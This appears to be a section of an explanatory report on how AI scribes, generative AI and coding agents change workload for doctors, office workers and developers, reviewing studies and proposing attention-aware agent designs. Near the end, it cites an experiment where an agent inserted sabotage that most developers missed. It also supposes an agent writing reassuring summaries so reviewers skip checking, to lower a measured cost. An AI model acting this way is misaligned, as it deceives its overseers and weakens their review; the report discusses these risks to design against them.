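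Doctors may also want the extra visits. Many earn a bonus for output, and clinicians in the study where burnout began at 51.9% became more willing to add urgent patients to their schedules. An appointment a doctor chooses to add is likely to be less stressful than one a manager adds, just as puzzles raised blood pressure less when people set their own pace than when the pace was imposed. Others noticed no new capacity, including one clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* who said that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

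Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure burnout over the same period, and Aslim and colleagues' main results cover time and output. The trials that did measure exhaustion were shorter than the studies that tracked visits, which didn't report it. Nobody has yet shown whether the relief lasts when schedules are fuller.

### Changes that arrive after a trial ends

The UCLA trial ended after two months. Clinics often book appointments weeks ahead, so a manager who wanted to use the saved time would barely have started doing so by then. *Panel size*, the number of patients a doctor is responsible for, changes even more slowly. None of the three rebound studies reports panel size or messages per doctor. Rotenstein and colleagues consider their estimates most robust for the first five months.

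Stopping early can also understate the benefits. MGMA's *Are AI tools making clinicians more productive?*, from a trade association for medical practices, describes a study of 220 primary care clinicians whose savings on documentation grew from about 7% to 15% over 150 days.

Researchers often report minutes per eight hours of scheduled care so that they can compare full-time and part-time doctors, but this measure misses rebound in the form of extra scheduled hours, however long a study lasts. Before they had scribes, the adopters at the five centres spent 2.68 hours on notes per eight scheduled hours, or 8.0 hours in a week with 24 scheduled hours. If a doctor saves 16 minutes per eight hours but adds three scheduled hours to the week, the weekly total is 8.1 hours. The doctor spends slightly longer on notes than before, while the published measure still shows a 10% improvement. Studies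 of load transfer should therefore report hours per week as well.

The baseline can also change after a trial ends. The Wisconsin health system later extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians and cut the number with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. Most trial participants had typed their own notes, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up a human scribe. For clinicians who later lost their human scribe, the relevant comparison is between checking a person's draft and checking a machine's. The change could mean more work for them, even if the software helps everyone who used to type.

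Afshar and Baumann explain that the Wisconsin health system tests its documentation and usage data for sudden shifts every two weeks, and investigates any it finds, because the vendor can change the software without notice. The system was already routinely collecting scores on the trial's exhaustion scale before the trial began. If it tracked exhaustion and weekly visits together, it could tell whether fuller schedules were cancelling out the relief, and it could hold appointments per clinic day at their current level until the scores showed that clinicians had room for more.

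## Generative AI and software agents in office work

Office workers often control their own pace. When generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, shortens their tasks, they can still end up with a heavier load because they fill the time they save with more work.

### Work that people give themselves

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they spent two days a week on site from April to December 2025 and interviewed about 40 people in engineering, product, design and operations. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

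Ye described the results in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school. People took on tasks that would once have gone to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example by running an AI process in the background while they reviewed code.

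Ye warns that the extra effort can then become the standard. If someone uses AI to answer a request in an hour instead of a day, colleagues may expect the next answer within an hour. This resembles the suspected loop in food delivery, except that no algorithm has to shorten the deadline.

In the moment, people talked about momentum and being able to do more. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Questionnaire results could therefore depend on whether people answer straight after using AI or at the end of a month.

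This is good evidence of how load can rise without anyone imposing it, but a study of one company without a control group can't show how often that happens or how much of the rise AI causes. Product launches, departures or a new manager could have made the same people busier. The interviews also relied on people's memories of how they had worked before. Ranganathan and Ye call the research "in-progress" in the article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026).

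At other companies, the extra work is less voluntary. A Harvard Business Review article excerpted by beSpacific reports that some firms reward employees for how much text they have AI process. Meta, according to the article, counts AI-generated lines of code when it evaluates engineers, which gives them something close to a quota.

### A survey of AI fatigue

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) presents a January 2026 survey by the Boston Consulting Group, which asked 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about their use of AI. The article defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

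*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of AI users surveyed said they had experienced brain fry. Those most at risk used multiple tools or oversaw multiple AI agents. ITPro reports that the share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. The survey also linked brain fry to more errors, decision fatigue and plans to quit.

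Fortune (2026) reports that people felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. The survey counted tools, and a single tool can run ten agents, so the result doesn't establish a limit on how much AI a person can handle, though it is sometimes read that way. People with four or more tools may also have more complicated jobs.

The 14% is hard to interpret. Respondents answered yes or no to whether they had *ever* had the experience, so one bad afternoon counts the same as daily exhaustion. They also had to identify the cause of their fatigue, which they may have gotten wrong. It would help to know how many of the same workers would say yes to the same question about email or meetings. The survey would also show the same links if people exhausted by bad jobs blamed AI, made mistakes and wanted to leave.

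According to BCG's summary, the survey also found that AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks. In BCG (2026), a larger survey with 10,990 respondents, 68% of employees at companies that were redesigning their work around AI reported higher job satisfaction, compared with 48% at companies that had only introduced the tools. BCG (2026) also reports more time saved in the first group. BCG advises companies on this kind of redesign, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that redesign work may be better employers anyway.

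### What activity logs can measure

Computer logs don't depend on workers' memories. ActivTrak (2026), a firm that sells software for monitoring employees, compared 10,584 people's computer activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%, and no category fell. AI users' focused time dropped by 23 minutes a day, according to ActivTrak.

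These figures can't be a simple measure of workload. Time rose by at least 27% in every category, which would stretch an eight-hour day to more than ten hours if the categories covered all of it. But TechIntelPro reports that the average workday across ActivTrak's data got 2% shorter, while weekend work rose by over 40%. The two results cover different groups of people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The categories may cover only a small part of the day, or people may have started using AI just as their jobs were getting busier.

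Percentages are also hard to judge without starting values. Time spent on email could have doubled from 10 minutes a day to 20, or from one hour to two. And a log of open applications doesn't record strain, since an hour of routine email may be easier than an hour of focused work. ActivTrak, whose own product is meant to supply reliable data on how AI changes work, concludes that most companies lack it.

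### Effort on a single task

Experiments on programmers measure effort more directly, although most are small. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 computer science students six pieces of code to read and then tested their understanding. The students could ask Google's Gemini for help while reading half of the pieces. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed, and they pressed a button as fast as they could. This secondary task measured how much attention the students had left over from the code.

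Reactions were 12.7% slower with AI during reading, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when nobody had access to the AI. Quiz scores were almost identical (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without), and NASA-TLX ratings didn't differ significantly. White and colleagues conclude that people don't notice the effort they put into managing AI.

That may be right, but the two measures weren't equally sensitive. The reaction-time analysis used 8,048 button presses, while the students completed only about 120 questionnaires, so a modest rise in felt effort could easily have gone undetected. The students also rated their effort after the quiz, which may have blurred their memory of the reading. The experiment set a minimum reading time for each piece of code, so students couldn't use AI to finish early. At work, a task that demands 11% more attention but takes half as long could still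 be less tiring overall.

Professional developers did notice extra effort when they used AI. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 employees of the software company SAP to keep a paper diary of their tasks for four days in 2025. Tasks done with AI scored about one point higher for mental load on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the type and length of task. Each extra minute of work added 0.007 points, so using AI was associated with as much extra load as lengthening a task by more than two hours.

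But the developers chose when to use AI, and they may have turned to it for the hardest problems. The study also encouraged them to use it for at least an hour a day, which could have led them to use it for tasks it didn't suit. Wristbands that recorded pulse, sweating and skin temperature explained almost none of the remaining variation in load, so a company couldn't replace the diary with a wearable.

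When asked in general, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to memorable or recent events when they report an overall impression than when they rate each task. The overall impressions and the task ratings could also both be accurate if AI reduces effort across the whole week but people reserve their hardest tasks for it.

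A preregistered experiment in Italy and Denmark found some evidence of the opposite effect. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students program with and without AI while sensors recorded their brain activity, eye movements, and skin and heart responses. A brain signal that tends to rise with mental demand was lower with AI in the first task, and students blinked more with AI in the second. Burelli and colleagues interpret both as signs of lower engagement, because the AI was doing some of the thinking. But each signal changed in only one of the two tasks, and the skin and heart measures didn't distinguish working with AI from working without it.

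The type of task could explain much of the disagreement. White's students had to understand existing code, so AI gave them more text to read and removed little work. But AI could write some of the code that Burelli's students had to produce. Doctors reported less exhaustion in the randomised trials of AI scribes, which also took over a lot of writing.

### Feeling faster

People can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower.

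That result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more).

The true gains were probably larger than measured, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speedup on submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The tasks they held back may have benefited even more.

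Many developers also refused to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for work on projects they chose themselves. The earlier trial had paid $150, which explains some of the reluctance. Still, turning down paid work to avoid coding without AI is decent evidence that developers find AI helpful, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how long tasks take. But this doesn't show that strain is low, because people can prefer a way of working that tires them out.

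METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) had expected a gap like this, because people are tempted to do work that AI makes easy even if it wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard. Ranganathan and Ye observed the same expansion of work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they remembered the 2025 result.

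So even a sincere report that AI makes work easier may be weak evidence about time spent or total load. People's effort ratings are more reliable than their estimates of speed, because effort is partly a feeling and people have direct access to it. But these ratings are more useful when people rate a single task soon after finishing it than when they rate AI in general.

In the second METR experiment, some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent was running. Timing one task can't measure load when a person has several in progress, and this problem will get worse.

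### How many agents one person can supervise

The idle time while an agent works tempts people to start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft Research. The users typically ran three sessions at once, and their individual maximums on their own computers ranged from three to eight. One developer who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

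The idle time disappears quickly. Suppose an agent works alone for some minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention to check its work and give it the next task.

| Agents | Person's time taken up if each works alone for 12 minutes | If each works alone for 4 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100%, with agents waiting |
| 4 | 100% | 100%, with agents waiting |
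| 5 | 100%, with agents waiting | 100%, with agents waiting |

Faster agents therefore use up a person's attention sooner, much as a shorter gap between shelves speeds up a picker. The easiest way to keep up is to check less. If each check takes two minutes instead of four, one person can keep seven of the slower agents busy instead of four. Output would double, and a productivity dashboard would show that gain but not the shorter checks.

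Carefully checking the work of one agent is already difficult. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times faster than an average adult reads. They also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When the software displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

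None of these experiments shows how many agents a person can supervise before errors increase. That would require varying the number of agents while holding the work constant and counting missed faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews older research on people who monitor several vehicles, robots or agents. Their oversight gets worse under time pressure or in cluttered conditions, and the number they can manage depends on the task. The review also notes that more automation often lowers workload in routine operation but makes people worse at recovering when it fails, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

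Handing more of the work to even a single agent may not lower mental load. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 students in two 20-minute sessions. In one session, an AI chat tool proposed code and the student made the changes. In the other, an agent edited the files itself. On a scale where 0 is the resting level, median load on the students' own projects was 0.94 with the agent and 0.67 with the chat tool. On unfamiliar code, it was 0.49 with the agent and 0.25 with the chat tool.

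This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody used both tools on the same kind of project, so each comparison is between different people. The 0.94 comes from only three students because the headset failed in two sessions. The six students who used the agent on unfamiliar code had a lower median load with it (0.49) than with the chat tool on their own projects (0.67). The study also had no session without AI. At most, it suggests that delegating more to an agent doesn't reliably reduce effort.

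### A dashboard for several agents

Better tools can make agents easier to supervise. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which helps a developer divide work among agents, keeps a log of each one, and shows on a single screen which have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary tools.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
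| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching between agents, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Success in redirecting agents, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

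This is a large improvement in output and reported effort, at least for sessions of about 15 minutes. But the tasks didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes, which may be the most tiring part of supervision. One participant admitted they were less likely to "deeply inspect" the agents' work when using the tool. Some of the drop in reported effort could therefore come from less checking, as it could for doctors who sign an AI scribe's notes without reading them.

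The developers also used some of the effort they saved to run about one more agent. That's harmless in a 15-minute trial, and total effort still fell. Over months, an employer could come to expect the higher number, and the tool would then have raised output without making anyone's day easier.

*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that helps people understand what a coding agent has done. People who used it reported lower workload than a control group on all three tasks, with the biggest differences in frustration and in how successful they felt. This is encouraging because the debugger made it easier to inspect the agent's work, rather than to skip inspecting it.

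### Agents that pay for attention

Both tools make supervision cheaper but leave the agent's own objective alone. An agent could instead be designed to treat a person's attention as a cost:

R′ = R − λ · A

where R is the value of the completed work and A is the number of minutes of attention it uses. A has to include the time spent answering questions, reviewing results and getting back to whatever the agent interrupted.

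Suppose a person gets six questions from agents in an hour. Each takes one minute to answer, and after every interruption the person needs five minutes to get back into their own work.

| When the agents ask | Answering | Getting back to work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As each question comes up | 6 min | 30 min | 36 min |
| In two batches of three | 6 min | 10 min | 16 min |
| In one batch | 6 min | 5 min | 11 min |

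Batching questions can also improve the work. Suppose an agent could guess an answer, with a 10% chance of a mistake that takes someone 30 minutes to fix. Guessing uses three minutes of that person's attention on average, and asking straight away uses six, so an agent that minimises the attention it uses would guess. Adding the question to a batch uses only one minute, so the agent would ask. The disadvantage is delay, and the agent needs something else to do until the batch goes out.

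Ye also recommends that teams batch non-urgent updates, protect time for focused work, and pause briefly before major decisions. The Berkeley study didn't test these proposals.

An agent penalized only for interruptions would ask less and guess more, and the person would have to find its mistakes during review. Counting the minutes that people actually spend on review doesn't fix this, because the agent could lower that number by writing a reassuring summary to persuade them not to look. A safer approach would be to penalize the agent for the time a proper review *should* take. If a careful person reads 30 lines of code a minute, a 300-line change would count as ten minutes whether or not anyone read it. The agent would then have a reason to make smaller changes, though it might also cram more into each line.

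Workload forecasts could supply another version of A. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated people to predict someone's NASA-TLX score before they attempt a task. An agent could use these predictions to choose the least demanding of several ways to present its work. But the forecast would miss whatever the questionnaire misses, including effort that people don't notice, and the agent would be optimising for a low predicted score.

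A hard limit may be more practical than a penalty. For instance, a company could bar agents from starting new tasks while more than 30 minutes of unreviewed work was waiting, so that the person's checking would set the pace. To check whether people were approving everything just to clear the queue, the company could occasionally insert a harmless, known fault and count how often reviewers caught it.

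The limit would have to apply to the person rather than to each agent. If every agent may interrupt twice an hour, someone with five agents can face ten interruptions an hour, just as a courier can work a full day on each of two apps. Agents from different companies would need to share a count of the interruptions and the review time they cause. Employers would have to stop rewarding people for how much AI they use, or a worker who reached the limit would have a good reason to get around it.
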